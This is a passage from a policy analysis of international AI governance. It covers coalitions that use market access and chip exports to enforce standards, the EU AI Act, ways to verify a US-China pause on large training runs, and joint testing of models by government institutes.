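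Earlier European rules have spread only partly beyond Europe. After the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, 58% of popular websites gave American users the right both to delete their data and to move it to another service, according to research that Siegmann and Anderljung cite. They expected a similar effect for parts of the EU's AI rules, particularly those on medical devices and some systems for managing workers, but thought it less likely for credit scoring and government uses, where markets are more regional. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* also expected only a limited Brussels effect. Both assessments were made before the law was adopted. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, published afterward, considered it too early to test the predictions.

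Other governments can also copy the rules, and companies may encourage them to. A multinational that already follows European rules in its home country has a reason to lobby for equivalent rules there, since its local competitors would then face the same costs. The club's standard could spread this way without threats against any government.

### When a state would join

The condition for a state parallels the one for a developer. A state joins if the trade it would lose by staying out, plus any benefit from taking part, exceeds the cost of adopting the rules.

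*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) contains the best-known model of this decision. Club members agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The model divides the world into 15 regions and covers 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. At $25 a ton, a 2% tariff was enough for every region to join. At $50, a tariff of about 5% achieved over 90% of the possible gains. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10% tariff.

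Nordhaus works through the American decision as an example, assuming a carbon price of $25, a tariff of 4% and a club that already includes every other rich country. The figures are in billions of 2011 dollars a year.

| | United States joins | United States stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Climate damage avoided | 10.7 | 7.3 |
| Effect of tariffs | 36.7 | −15.6 |
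| Total | 35.5 | −8.6 |

Without tariffs, the United States would be $8.2 billion better off staying out, but with tariffs it would be $44.1 billion better off joining.

Most of that gain would not carry over to an AI club. The $36.7 billion comes from tariffs that the United States would impose on the remaining outsiders. A ban on non-compliant AI services brings in no such income, and it deprives the members' own businesses of services they might want. Without the $36.7 billion, joining beats staying out by only $7.4 billion, so a somewhat costlier standard could make staying out the better choice.

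An AI club does have an advantage over a climate club. Most of the benefit of a country's emission cuts goes to other countries, whereas AI safety rules also protect the people of the country that adopts them. Some states would probably adopt such rules without the threat of a penalty, so the model's result that no state joins without one is too pessimistic for AI.

The failure at $100 is more relevant to AI. A stricter standard raises the cost of joining but not the penalty for staying out. With medium tariffs, the global average carbon price was lower under a $100 target than under a $50 one, because most countries preferred to pay the tariff. An AI club that sets its standard too high could likewise end up with less safety.

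A later model that includes global supply chains shows more clearly how much the first members matter. In *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025) compared clubs started by the EU alone, by the EU and the United States, and by those two with China. Every country complied in all three cases, but the clubs achieved from 33% to 68% of the carbon cut that ideal worldwide pricing would bring, depending on who started them. The founders must therefore have mainly affected how strict a standard the club could sustain. For AI, this suggests that the EU could start a club without either superpower, but would have to settle for a milder standard.

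The threat has to depend on whether a country joins the coalition. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour also modelled ordinary carbon border taxes, which charge for the emissions from producing imported goods but don't punish countries for staying out. These taxes achieved only 3.4% of the ideal cut in emissions.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

A club can check individual developers or the governments that regulate them. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) proposes checking governments. An International AI Organization would certify that a country's laws meet minimum standards and that its regulators can enforce them. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export AI chips to those countries.

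Aviation works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, audits how well each state supervises its airlines, but it cannot punish a state that does badly. The countries where that state's airlines want to land impose the punishment instead. If the American aviation regulator finds that a country falls short of the UN agency's standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States. China and the EU have related rules. An airline that wants access to the largest markets therefore needs a home government that meets the standards.

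Trager and colleagues suggest that certified countries should license large training runs (for example, 10²⁴ operations), the companies that conduct them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. National regulators would carry out the inspections, so countries with frontier developers would not have to show company secrets to an international body. Small or poor countries could ask that body to monitor companies for them, which would make joining cheaper.

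The proposal also makes enforcement a condition of certification. A member that kept trading with uncertified countries would risk losing its own certification, and its companies could then lose access to every other member's market. This discourages members from leaving others to punish rule-breakers. Members could avoid enforcing the rules only if they acted together.

Trager and colleagues warn that if a key state or a few large markets left, the agreement might not survive, or might be reduced to a weaker version in which members are only asked to enforce the rules. Each departure also shrinks the remaining market, so the next member has less to lose by leaving, which is most dangerous for a club that is only just large enough.

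Certifying countries rather than companies also makes the club depend much more on the United States. Anthropic or Google can comply with company certification even if the US government opposes the rules, but under country certification an American developer that meets every standard still loses market access if its government refuses to regulate. The other members would then have to give up most frontier models or make an exception large enough to defeat the scheme. A club that started without the United States would therefore do better to certify companies first.

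### Withholding chips instead of customers

A club could also threaten a developer's supply of chips. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids members to export nuclear material to states that don't accept international safeguards. An international agency would judge whether each country regulates frontier AI to an agreed standard. Members would refuse to sell large quantities of advanced chips to countries that failed, but could resume sales once those countries complied.

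With this change, the states that hold chokepoints matter again. Belfield says the agreement needs the active participation of only a small group, made up of the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea together produce less than 4% of world GDP, so in the worked example they would add less than 1.6 to the profit at stake in a market club. They matter in a chip club because each has a supplier that is very hard to replace. The EU would matter to a chip club mainly because ASML is in the Netherlands, and India's large market would add almost nothing.

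Withholding chips is also a more severe threat. A developer expelled from a market loses the profit it made there, whereas one denied new chips may fall behind in every market. If that eventually cost the developer in the example half its worldwide profit, it would have 20 at stake instead of 6, and would comply even if compliance cost 8. Belfield argues that stockpiles offer little protection because new generations of chips quickly make old ones uncompetitive. That is true for a developer trying to stay at the frontier, but less so for one that only wants to keep running its existing models.

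The threat works best against countries that import chips, such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia, whose planned data centres would need enormous numbers of them. Belfield expects that such countries might resent the limits, and that critics would object to a permanent divide between states that are allowed to have powerful AI and states that are not. American controls already cut China off from the best chips, and the agreement would let it regain access by adopting the standards. China would have little reason to do so unless it believed that Washington would allow the sales.

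The United States is the one country that the agreement can't discipline, because it designs most of the chips. The Netherlands and Taiwan would have to withhold machines and chips from American companies, and they already have trouble resisting American demands about China. The United States, however, could start such a scheme alone, and it could work for a time while foreign designers lag well behind Nvidia. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) reports a proposal by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, that the United States should restrict sales of its leading chips to buyers who accept minimum standards.

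### The European Union as a test

The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, is the closest thing to a working standards club for frontier AI. Regulators check companies under the Act, which applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever the developer is based.

Duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, began to apply on 2 August 2025. Developers must document their models, give information to businesses that build on them, have a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. The act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

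The act gave the European Commission the power to enforce these duties from 2 August 2026. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to withdraw a model. If the developer in the example has a turnover of 200, the largest fine is 6. If it could save 2 by secretly ignoring the rules, that fine would deter it if the chance of getting caught were above one third. If it could save 8, the largest fine would not deter it even if it were certain to be caught, and the Commission would also have to rely on the threat of withdrawal.

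In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the first to sign. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the act, but the act still applies to Meta. No leading Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

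The signatures are reasonable evidence that a market of the EU's size can influence American developers without their government's support. They are weaker evidence that developers would accept a demanding standard. Several signatories already tested their models for dangerous abilities and published safety policies, so the code probably cost them little extra. They resemble the developer with a compliance cost of 2, and the EU does not yet know how they would respond to a standard with a compliance cost of 8.

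Companies sometimes keep products out of Europe. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, about two months later than in most other countries, after the Irish data protection regulator raised questions. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back Apple Intelligence features in the EU because of the bloc's competition rules for large platforms, and it released them there the following spring. These disputes concerned privacy and competition law more than the AI Act. Both companies delayed their products but stayed in the EU market.

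In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU its open-weight models that process images as well as text, blaming unpredictable regulation. The threat of losing market access is weakest against developers that give their models away, as Meta does with these, because they have little direct income to lose by leaving a market.

#### American pressure

The United States has tried to deter governments from keeping such rules. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance warned European leaders in Paris against excessive regulation of AI. In August 2025 President Trump threatened to impose tariffs on countries whose digital rules discriminate against American companies, and to restrict their access to American chips. That December the US Trade Representative named European companies, including Mistral and SAP, that could face fees or restrictions in retaliation. The threat to restrict chips uses the same leverage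 as the Secure Chips Agreement, but to oppose regulation.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, by up to 16 months. European companies had also asked for a delay, so American pressure was at most part of the reason. The proposal left the duties for general-purpose models in force, but it shows that a club's standard can weaken before any member leaves. Developers who expect more delays also have less reason to spend money on compliance.

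Nordhaus assumes that a treaty would change trade law to forbid retaliation against the club. The EU has no such protection, so a state deciding whether to keep a rule has to count the expected cost of American retaliation, which could easily exceed the cost of the rule itself.

### A club without the United States or China

China's absence does little to reduce a club's leverage over OpenAI and Anthropic, since neither sells there, but it matters more for leverage over Chinese developers. Siegmann and Anderljung noted in 2022 that the dominant Chinese technology companies mostly did not operate abroad, and that those operating abroad tended to have separate products for foreign markets. If a Chinese developer made a profit of 40 and earned only 4% of it in the club, it would risk losing 1.6 by not complying, so it would not comply even at a cost of 2.

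Many Chinese models are open-weight, so people in member states could download them even if the developer sold nothing there. Members could punish local companies that offer such a model as a service, but they could not recall the copies. A coalition without China can still protect its members' people from unsafe commercial products, but it needs China to ensure that every frontier model in the world meets the standard.

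A club without the United States could have a large enough combined market, but it would be difficult for other reasons. If every country except the United States and China joined, the club would have about 57% of world GDP, and the developer in the example would have 22.8 at stake, almost three times the higher compliance cost. The EU, Japan, the UK, Canada, South Korea and Australia would be enough by themselves, since the developer would have 12 at stake and complying and extending the standard worldwide would cost it 10.8 in total.

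The US government could still change the developer's decision by penalizing American companies that comply, which would add to the developer's costs. With a 15% club and a compliance cost of 2, the developer already pays 5, including the cost of its second version, to protect a profit of 6, so any penalty above 1 would make it leave. The government could also forbid compliance outright, and then a law-abiding American company would not comply, however large the foreign market.

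The club's own threat to exclude non-compliant developers would also become less credible. Members can exclude a single developer and buy from its competitors, but if every American developer refuses to comply, they have to choose between non-compliant models and weaker ones, such as Mistral's. Their businesses would bear much of the cost of a ban, and that cost would rise as they relied more on AI.

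As the EU's code suggests, a club without the United States can work as long as Washington merely disapproves. It might fail if Washington actively worked against it, so it isn't a sufficient coalition in the strict sense. Members can improve their chances by keeping compliance costs low and including enough large economies that no single trade threat breaks up the group.

### Models that developers never sell

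A developer may keep its strongest model for internal use, such as writing software or doing AI research. Customers in the club don't buy that model, so the developer loses no sales if the club excludes it from the market. A strict standard could even encourage this, since a developer could avoid the cost of compliance by delaying release while still using the model internally.

The club can avoid this problem by applying its rules to the whole company. Suppose a developer earns 6 in the club from models that meet the standard, while secretly using a stronger, untested one. If the developer must test every large model it trains in order to sell anything in the club, it again risks losing the whole 6. The licences that Trager and colleagues propose work like this, because they cover training as well as release. Their proposed ban on goods whose supply chains include uncertified AI could also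 cover a product that an internal model helped to design, though customs officers would struggle to detect the model's involvement.

The AI Act is less clear about models used only internally. It doesn't cover research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Its preamble exempts models used for purely internal processes if they are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But it also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A developer could therefore argue that a powerful model it uses only for its own research falls outside the act, and the Commission could argue that the act covers it.

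Even a clear rule would be hard to enforce, because officials first have to know that the model exists. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the companies that run data centres should keep records for regulators. These companies can probably work out from billing and basic technical data whether a customer is training a frontier model and how much compute it uses, without seeing the customer's code. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to a developer that uses its own data centre, so that it could not avoid them by calling the work internal. They warn that the scheme depends on many countries adopting it, because developers could otherwise move their work to places with weaker oversight.

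These records would come from the states that host the data centres, above all the United States. A club of large markets could demand them from any developer that wants to sell to its members, but it would need American cooperation to check them. The club has no leverage over a developer that sells nothing commercially, such as one whose only customer is its own government. Only the home state, or a host state whose data centres the developer needs, could make that developer follow the rules.

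## Verifying an agreement between rivals

Unlike members of a standards club, who can often rely on each other's regulators, the United States and China could not take each other's word about a limit on training, because either might gain a lasting lead by secretly breaking it. Each would want evidence that the other could not easily fake. To get it, they may need help from states with no frontier developer, or even no AI industry.

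Good verification can make it worthwhile to keep an agreement. In the earlier prisoners' dilemma, each state valued both stopping at 10, both racing at 2 and racing alone at 12. Now let *q* be the chance that the other side detects secret training, after which the agreement collapses and both race. Then:

- value of cheating = 12(1 − *q*) + 2*q* = 12 − 10*q*

Keeping the agreement is worth 10, so cheating becomes the worse choice once *q* is above 20%. If racing alone were worth 30, *q* would have to be above about 71%. A government that expects enormous gains from superintelligence therefore needs much closer monitoring. Cheating must also be detected before the cheater finishes, which may leave only about a month. In *Part III* of a series on verification hardware, Aarne and Petrie (2025) model a similar choice and conclude that an agreement could be stable under reasonable assumptions,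 though their model allows each state only two actions.

### The four roles

States can play four roles in verification. The inspected states have to show what their developers are doing. States that make chips can report how many exist and who first received them. Host states can open the data centres on their territory to inspectors, including those that foreign companies rent. Finally, someone both sides trust has to do the checking.

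| Role | States that could fill it | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Inspected state | United States and China | None |
| Accounting for chips | Taiwan, South Korea and the United States; China for the chips it makes itself | Some, because records from different layers overlap |
| Opening data centres | United States and China; Gulf states if their planned sites are built | Few, unless the chips move elsewhere |
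| Inspecting | Any state or organisation that both rivals trust | Many |

No state can be inspected in place of another. If Canada opened all its data centres to inspectors, the United States would still learn nothing about training in China. The United States and China would each have a veto over verification for the same reason they have one over the pause itself.

Inspectors need technical skill and a reputation for honesty, but their country needs no chips or developers. Dozens of states could train a few hundred engineers for the work, but both rivals have to accept the same inspectors. Suppose Washington and Beijing would each accept ten countries, and only one country is on both lists. That country would be indispensable, like F in the six-state example. If the lists had three countries in common, none of the three would have a veto, though together they would form a blocking group.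 Rivals who want to avoid depending on one neutral state should therefore build relationships with several.

### Counting chips from the factory onward

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways a state could break a training limit. The state could declare a permitted training run and carry out a forbidden one, use a known data centre for undeclared work, or build a secret data centre. A cheater will choose whichever method is hardest to detect, so the overall chance of detection is roughly that of the weakest check. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations at declared sites but only 10% at hidden ones, a state that cheats has about a 10% chance of being caught.

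Hidden data centres need chips, and counting chips is the best way to find out whether any are missing. Inspectors would register each AI chip at the factory, then check the whereabouts of a random sample until the chips wear out and their owners destroy them. If inspectors check a share *p* of all chips and a cheater has diverted *n* of them, then:

- chance of finding at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

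Aarne and Petrie use this calculation for tampered devices, but it works equally well for missing ones. If inspectors check one chip in a thousand, they have a 63% chance of detecting a diversion of 1,000 chips and a 99% chance of detecting a diversion of 5,000. At the speeds given earlier, 1,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about a month. A cheater with only 100 would need about ten months for the same run and would have less than a 10% chance of being caught in any one check. If inspectors repeated the check every month, the cheater's chance of being caught during the run would also be 63%.

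The register would depend heavily on Taiwan, since TSMC packages nearly every major AI chip. MIRI's *Summary* describes a draft treaty under which AI chip factories would have to accept monitoring or close, and a technical body would track and approve sales of advanced chips. Beijing would object to treating Taiwan as a state, but it might accept records from TSMC, perhaps under an arrangement like the one that lets nuclear inspectors work in Taiwan.

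Other states could check Taiwan's figures against shipments of high-bandwidth memory. If each processor needs six stacks and the memory makers have shipped 6 million, enough for 1 million processors, a register that lists only 700,000 is probably incomplete. South Korea and the United States, where the memory makers are based, could make up for some gaps in Taiwan's records. No foreign state could do the same for chips that Huawei designs and Chinese factories produce with Chinese memory, so China would have to open those factories to inspectors.

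The register would also miss chips that customers bought before it existed. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues propose finding these through sales records, compulsory reporting, measurements of electricity use, whistleblowers and intelligence, with help from police in each country. The search would be especially awkward in China because many of the chips there were smuggled. If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, there are enough smuggled chips for more than 600 runs of 10²⁴ operations a month. Chinese companies would be unlikely to declare them if the US government could then act against their suppliers, so the agreement would probably need an amnesty.

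Some chips would be in third countries, where either rival's companies could rent them. Baker and colleagues suggest using export controls and energy policy to keep AI hardware in cooperative states. That works for new data centres, but once a Gulf state has a multi-gigawatt campus, inspectors need its permission to enter. The host government could also help establish who is responsible for a violation. It should notice one on its territory sooner than a foreign inspector could, so if it fails to report it, the other parties have some reason to suspect it was complicit.

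### Checking what the chips are doing

Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what it is computing. MIRI would require large clusters to be in facilities open to inspection, a rule based partly on START I, the 1991 treaty that reduced American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access, and a site would have to close if they could not confirm how it used its chips. Members could also request short-notice inspections of facilities covered by the agreement.

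Inspectors could check a training run without watching every calculation. The developer would give them a confidential record of the run, and they would repeat randomly chosen parts of it on computers they trust. If the results didn't match, the record would be false. Power meters could show whether the chips had used more electricity than the declared work required. Inspectors might also limit how fast chips can exchange data, a method that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines in depth. This would hinder the training of large models, which requires very fast connections among many chips, but still allow many uses of finished models.

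Chips could also keep records of their own use. Some can already block unapproved system software and process data without exposing it to the computer's owner, which is called confidential computing. These features could allow a chip to sign a certificate showing which code and data produced a model. But China would have to trust chips designed by an American company, and the United States would have to trust Huawei's. Baker and colleagues also doubt that current features would withstand a determined government, because individual researchers with small budgets have broken similar ones. If a flaw were in the hardware, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost about $120 billion.

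Separate devices beside the chips avoid part of this problem. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Verification for International AI Governance* that new features inside chips would take several years to spread, but that engineers might design, build and install external devices in as little as several months. The shorter estimate seems optimistic for a system that may need millions of devices, and Baker and colleagues list several unsolved technical problems. But the devices don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so the rivals could have them made in an older factory that both can inspect. Countries such as Germany and Singapore, which have older chip factories but can't make leading AI processors, could host that work.

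#### Hardware for two blocs that distrust each other

Aarne and Petrie's proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would put a security processor next to each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could prove what the chip had done or stop it from breaking agreed rules. To make the processor trustworthy, two rival blocs could each design and manufacture a version to the same specification. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Each bloc could also build its own enclosure, with one nested inside the other.

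A hidden flaw in one bloc's processor would then be of little use, because the other bloc's processor would block it. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the device if they believed the blocs would not collude. The design suits an agreement led by the United States and China, but it becomes harder to implement with each additional bloc that insists on its own component.

Production would still need close supervision. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc keep at least one representative at every factory involved, and that independent laboratories examine a random sample of finished devices. The states that host the factories would have to admit these representatives. The system would not cover older chips that lack the hardware, so inspectors would still have to find and monitor large stocks of them.

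Hardware that can stop a chip from working also lets negotiators create vetoes. Harack and colleagues discuss systems in which chips need regular digital licences, and several parties hold the keys that issue them. If five states hold one key each and a licence needs all five, each has a veto, even a state with no AI technology. If any three keys are enough, no single state can block a licence, but any three states together can.

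### Intelligence agencies and staff

Rivals can begin some kinds of verification without new equipment. Intelligence agencies can intercept communications, recruit informants and study satellite images without the monitored state's consent. MIRI's draft agreement would commit the United States and China to verify compliance with their own agencies, and would forbid members to obstruct verification. A third state with weak intelligence services could rely on American and Chinese agencies to watch each other's countries, since each side would have a strong incentive to search thoroughly for violations by the other.

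Intelligence is less useful for convincing others. An intelligence agency may be unable to publish its evidence without exposing a source, and other governments know the agency might exaggerate. Interviews with employees are easier to share, but the inspected government has to let inspectors speak to them in private. Large projects have many people to interview. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft staff, and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. But a government could confine a secret project to a small, carefully chosen team, and that will become easier as AI does more of the work.

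Whistleblowers need protection as well as a way to report. MIRI's draft includes confidential channels, but an engineer who exposed a secret Chinese or American project might have to leave the country. A state willing to take in such people would provide protection that neither rival could credibly offer its own citizens.

| Method | Whose cooperation it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Taiwan, South Korea and the United States; China for its own production | Older and smuggled chips |
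| Inspecting declared sites | The inspected states and other host states | Hidden sites |
| Devices beside the chips | The same states, and a manufacturer that both sides can inspect | Millions of devices to make and install |
| Features inside chips | Chip designers, manufacturers and their governments | Distrust of a rival's chips |
| National intelligence | None from the inspected state | Evidence that is hard to share |
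| Interviews and whistleblowers | The inspected state, or a refuge elsewhere | Small, loyal teams |

Only the methods that rely on intelligence gathering and people are close to ready. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify detailed rules on what data centres compute, but could probably do so after a few years of serious work. A pause that began sooner would have to rely on cruder evidence, and might require shutting down chips that could keep running under a better verification system.

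### A data centre that neither side controls

Inspection puts secrets at risk on both sides. A developer doesn't want a rival's inspectors to copy its model, and the inspectors don't want the developer to see their tests in advance. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides inspect and guard, preferably in a state not closely aligned with either.

Equipment in the developer's own data centre would produce a short code from the data in use there, including the model. The code would reveal nothing about the data, but if the data were later changed, it would no longer match the code. The developer would then send the data to the neutral site, where the code would be used to check that the data is genuine. Computers there would run tests that both sides had approved, and only the result would leave the building. Each side could keep the right to wipe the machines if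 someone attacked the site.

People might still need to settle unclear cases. Harack and colleagues suggest letting an assessor examine selected data and report only a yes or no for each judgement. Because even an honest assessor could remember a lot of what they saw, they might have to accept a ban on working for any government or major AI company for some years. In extreme cases, the assessor might have to live in isolation, though Harack and colleagues consider this unworkable in most situations.

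A country could host such a site without having an AI industry. Singapore, for instance, is a possible host because it has good relations with both Washington and Beijing, and its AI safety institute could supply some expertise. Harack and colleagues think hosting would give a country little diplomatic power, especially if the rivals built several sites in different countries. The host's leverage would be harder to dismiss if there were only one site, because its government could seize the building or refuse entry to staff.

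The rivals could go further and move much of their computing power to neutral countries. A state that left the agreement would then risk losing the chips it had placed there, which would make its promise to stay more credible. The hosts would need abundant electricity, which would leave far fewer eligible countries. Even a small neutral site would also face some security problems that have no publicly known solution.

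### Missiles and nuclear material

The United States and the Soviet Union verified a Cold War arms treaty themselves, without inspectors from neutral countries. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, they agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles. American inspectors visited Soviet bases, Soviet inspectors visited American ones, and each side kept a permanent team outside one of the other's missile factories.

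The treaty had two parties, but verifying it required the cooperation of seven other states. The United States had missile sites in Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany, and Soviet missiles stood in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Each of these governments had to let the other side's inspectors onto its territory. An AI agreement would face the same problem wherever American or Chinese developers use data centres abroad.

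The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether countries divert nuclear material from civilian uses to weapons. More than 180 states have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the treaty requires them to accept the agency's inspections. Its inspectors come from many countries, and the agency can refer violations to the UN Security Council. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines each of the agency's methods as a guide for AI.

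The difference in membership comes largely from the number of states to inspect. If each of *n* states inspected all the others, there would be *n*(*n* − 1) sets of inspections, which is two for two states, 90 for ten and 32,220 for 180. A shared inspectorate would need only one set per state. A pause between the United States and China could therefore start with mutual inspection, but it would need a common body if dozens of countries joined.

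An international agency doesn't replace national verification efforts. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, according to Baker and colleagues. States can also refuse particular inspectors, as Iran did in 2023 when it barred several of the IAEA's most experienced experts. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept IAEA inspections only voluntarily, so the agency has never had to verify limits on American and Russian warheads.

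### Would rivals trust anyone else?

One objection to giving neutral states a role is that governments may believe only their own inspectors when their survival is at stake. The INF Treaty supports this objection. A neutral country might lack the skill to detect a clever violation, or might give in to pressure from one side. If both rivals insisted on inspecting each other directly, F in the six-state example would lose its veto, and the minimal sufficient coalition would shrink to A and B.

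Great powers have accepted outside inspectors before, though under easier conditions than AI would present. Russia and the United States let the Chemical Weapons Convention's international inspectorate verify the destruction of their declared stockpiles, which Russia completed in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Both governments had already decided to give up these weapons, so an inspector who learned their secrets could do limited harm. The convention also allows short-notice inspections of suspected violations, but no member asked for one in its first 25 years.

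The value of the secrets is another reason not to rely only on rivals. An American inspector in a Chinese data centre, or a Chinese inspector in an American one, might be able to steal a model or learn how engineers trained it. Each government would like to send its own inspectors abroad but admit less threatening ones at home. Neutral inspectors, or a neutral data centre, could be the compromise that lets both accept the deal.

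Third states also need credible evidence if they are to help punish violations. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned. Russia denied it, the treaty had no independent inspectorate to examine the claim, and the United States withdrew in 2019. A neutral body could have given other governments an independent finding instead of only two conflicting accounts, though it might not have saved the treaty. An AI agreement that relied on a wide group of states for sanctions would need such findings more than the INF Treaty did.

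The objection therefore weakens neutral inspectors' claim to a veto. A pause of a few months might work with American and Chinese inspectors alone, if both governments could tolerate some uncertainty about chips abroad. But a pause of several years would still need chipmaking states to account for new production and host states to open their data centres, whoever carried out the inspections.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

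The US and Chinese governments have so far agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of incidents. After President Xi's visit to the United States on 23–25 September, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) listed an AI dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. The White House text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical but uses the administration's term "super intelligence". The published sentences don't define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one or give either side a right to check what the other reports.

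The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. However, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that President Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. It also reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the dialogue to include exchanging good practices for testing models before release.

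Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's September list contains no such commitment. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

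Even a detailed agreement on AI-enabled weapons would be very hard to verify. Harack and colleagues judge that the ability to verify such rules is very limited today and would still be limited after five years of serious effort. An inspector would have to examine secret military systems, and a government could remove the human from a decision by changing the software after the inspector left.

The incident channel could still be useful as a first step. MIRI's suggested path to a treaty starts with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, while each country begins to track its own chips. The second stage adds secure channels between senior officials and advance notice of large training runs. Joint trials of verification methods come next, and binding limits come last. The September agreement provides one part of the second stage, but most of the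 first is still missing.

Neither the United States nor China has yet promised to admit inspectors, so neither has taken on even the role of an inspected state. The published texts give no role to Taiwan, South Korea, other host states or neutral inspectors. Congress is considering a system to track exported chips, but its purpose is to keep them out of China. The system could help Washington find missing chips, but Beijing would have no reason to accept an American register as proof of what American developers are doing at home.

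## Testing models together

In shared evaluation, states pool their methods, staff and results to judge what AI models can do and how they fail. This is the easiest of the five aims to begin because it doesn't require limiting anyone's training. Testers may look for dangerous skills, such as breaking into computer networks, or for weak safeguards, such as an assistant that refuses a criminal's request in English but carries it out in another language. A government can use the results to decide whether a model may enter its market, or to warn banks and hospitals about a new kind of attack.

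### The best test and the states that believe it

The technical side comes close to the best-shot rule. If British testers find that a model can help to design a dangerous virus, Japanese testers don't have to find it again. Suppose three testing bodies have an 80%, a 50% and a 30% chance of detecting a dangerous ability. If the two weaker ones find only what the strongest finds, the group's chance is 80%. If the three bodies' mistakes are unrelated, the group's chance is 93%, because all three miss the ability only 7% of the time (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.7). Testers tend to use similar methods and overlook similar things, so the real figure would lie between the two, as under Cornes's "better shot" rule.

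But a finding changes nothing in a country whose government doesn't believe it. Let *d* be the chance that the group detects the ability and *a* the chance that a particular state acts on the finding. Then:

- chance that the state responds to the danger = *d* × *a*

Suppose *d* is 80% and a state that only reads the published summary has a 40% chance of acting on it. The state then responds 32% of the time. Improving the test until *d* is 95% raises this only to 38%. If taking part in the testing would make the state 90% likely to act, inviting its experts raises the figure to 72% with *d* still at 80%. These numbers are invented, and participation may build less trust than they assume. Still, a group with an excellent testing body can have good reason to admit members who add little technical skill.

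To test models together, a coalition needs at least one highly skilled testing body and every state that it expects to act on the results. It also needs access to the model. Nobody can refuse access to an open-weight model after its release. For a closed model, the developer has to agree or its home state has to compel the developer to give access. Any customer can test a closed model after release, but only the developer can provide it earlier, switch off its safeguards or explain its training.

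A developer and its home state can together block thorough testing of a closed model. No single testing body can block it as long as another is good enough to do the work. A state that ignores the results mainly fails to protect its own people, but if the developer's home state ignores them, a dangerous model may go on sale everywhere. Shared evaluation of an American model can start with one company, one testing body and one government, and it becomes more valuable with each additional government that takes the results seriously.

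### The network of government institutes

The main group for joint model testing is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The same ten founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, so no founder has formally left. China and India have never joined.

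The network took its new name in December 2025, when Britain also became its coordinator. At first, members had worked on particular risks, such as AI-generated content, as well as on testing. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, they now concentrate on the science of measurement, partly because public trust helps people to adopt AI. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points members had agreed on by February 2026. For example, testers should state their purpose in advance, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and consider different languages and cultures. In July 2026 the network completed its first guide to good practice, for independent evaluators.

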